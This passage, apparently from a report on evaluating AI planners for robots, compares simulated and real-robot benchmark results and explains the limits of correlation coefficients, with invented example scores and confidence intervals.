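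These results show that simulation can be hard too. A simulator that includes hands, cloth and contact can expose the same kinds of weakness as a physical robot. A household benchmark with a ready-made "put in washing machine" skill would hide this weakness. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave models several levels of control, starting with direct motor commands, on simulated robots and a real four-legged one. This design helps to find where such problems begin.

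Results on physical robots are improving quickly too. QbitAI (量子位, 2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型*, reports results from Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF on real two-armed robots. It has 16 tasks with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later, still less than half. If both models had the full 480 attempts, the gain of 21.6 points has a margin of error of about six points, so it is clearly not due to chance. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

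Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found a similar acceleration on five robot benchmarks that the company has followed since January 2025. Within three months, the share of tasks in which the best system succeeds in at least four out of five attempts grew from a quarter to 43%. Most real-robot tasks remained unsolved, and the robots were still slow. The company projects that if this pace holds, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading physical benchmark within a year, in minutes and for about $12 each. Three months is a short time to base a forecast on, but any estimate of the gap between simulated and physical success will probably go out of date quickly.

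### Correlating simulated and real scores

A simulator can be useful even if its scores are too high, as long as models that do better in it also do better on real robots. Researchers commonly measure this with Pearson's correlation coefficient. If model i scores xᵢ in simulation and yᵢ on a real robot, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

A correlation of 1 means that the points lie on a straight rising line, and 0 means no linear relationship. According to Cai, Wu and colleagues, researchers have shown that simulation predicts real results for short tabletop tasks, including a few with soft objects, but not for long household activities. The work they cite includes SIMPLER, which runs policies made for real robots in simulated copies of real test setups. These policies produce movements directly, so good agreement between their simulated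 and real results would not show that a skill-based planning score predicts how often a robot finishes a chore.

The correlation coefficient r does not measure the size of the gap between simulated and real success rates. If four models score 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% in simulation but 35%, 25%, 15% and 5% on a robot, r is 1, even though every model scores 60 percentage points lower on the robot. Such a simulator is useful for choosing among the models but not for predicting their real success rates.

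One weak model can also make the agreement look much better than it is. These are invented scores for four models:

| Model | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 82% | 40% |
| C | 84% | 45% |
| D | 5% | 0% |

Among models A, B and C, the correlation between simulated and real success is r = −0.5, so the simulator doesn't help choose between them. Adding D raises r to 0.98. The simulator can be used to rule out a very poor model, but someone choosing a planner will usually be comparing good ones.

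Most comparisons include few models, which leaves the coefficient very uncertain. For an observed r of 0.9, the standard approximate 95% intervals are:

| Number of models | Interval for r |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 0.95 |

These intervals treat the models as independent, although several versions of one company's model may share the same strengths. With only two models, r is always 1 or −1 if their scores differ in both tests. The real-robot trial by Jung and colleagues compared two versions of one model, before and after training, so its correlation coefficient would not be meaningful even though the scores improved in both tests.

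A benchmark builder should publish the individual pairs of simulated and real scores, the average gap and the correlation among the strongest models. A separate correlation across tasks for each model would also be useful, because a simulator might rank models correctly but wrongly make handling cloth look easier than handling plates, which would mislead anyone deciding what work to give a robot.

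### The case for simulation

Physical tests have serious weaknesses of their own. RoboArena relies on volunteers to compare pairs of robot-control systems on real robots. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that volunteers often did not finish their assigned comparisons. RoboArena now marks the systems with few results, one of which was competing for first place. In a simulator, a benchmark builder can give every model the same number of attempts from the same starting states.

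Simulation also makes large tests easier because simulators can run many episodes at once. At an hour each, the 800 LIBERO-PRO episodes would take months of working days on a single robot. A company with enough equipment can also run large physical tests. XDOF's six workstations complete 480 trials a day, or one every 18 minutes per workstation if they run around the clock. Most research groups cannot match that, and the SenseNova study had only 3 to 23 trials for each result in the table above.

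Simulation also lets builders safely run tests that could be dangerous with a real robot, such as checking whether a planner turns off the stove. In the virtual apartment, GPT-6 Astra let a sink overflow and burned food without causing real damage. Cai, Wu and colleagues cite another study in which researchers had to halt trials on a real robot because the model's actions were unsafe.

Lastly, a simulator can isolate planning. If every skill works whenever its preconditions hold, a robot that puts the milk in the oven has planned badly or misread the scene, since its gripper cannot be at fault. A builder can get part of this benefit in a real kitchen by having a person carry out each skill the model names. The model would still have to handle real images, clutter and delays. Comparing that score with the simulated one would test how well the planning carries over, and repeating the chores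 with the robot's own arm would measure how much success is lost to control.
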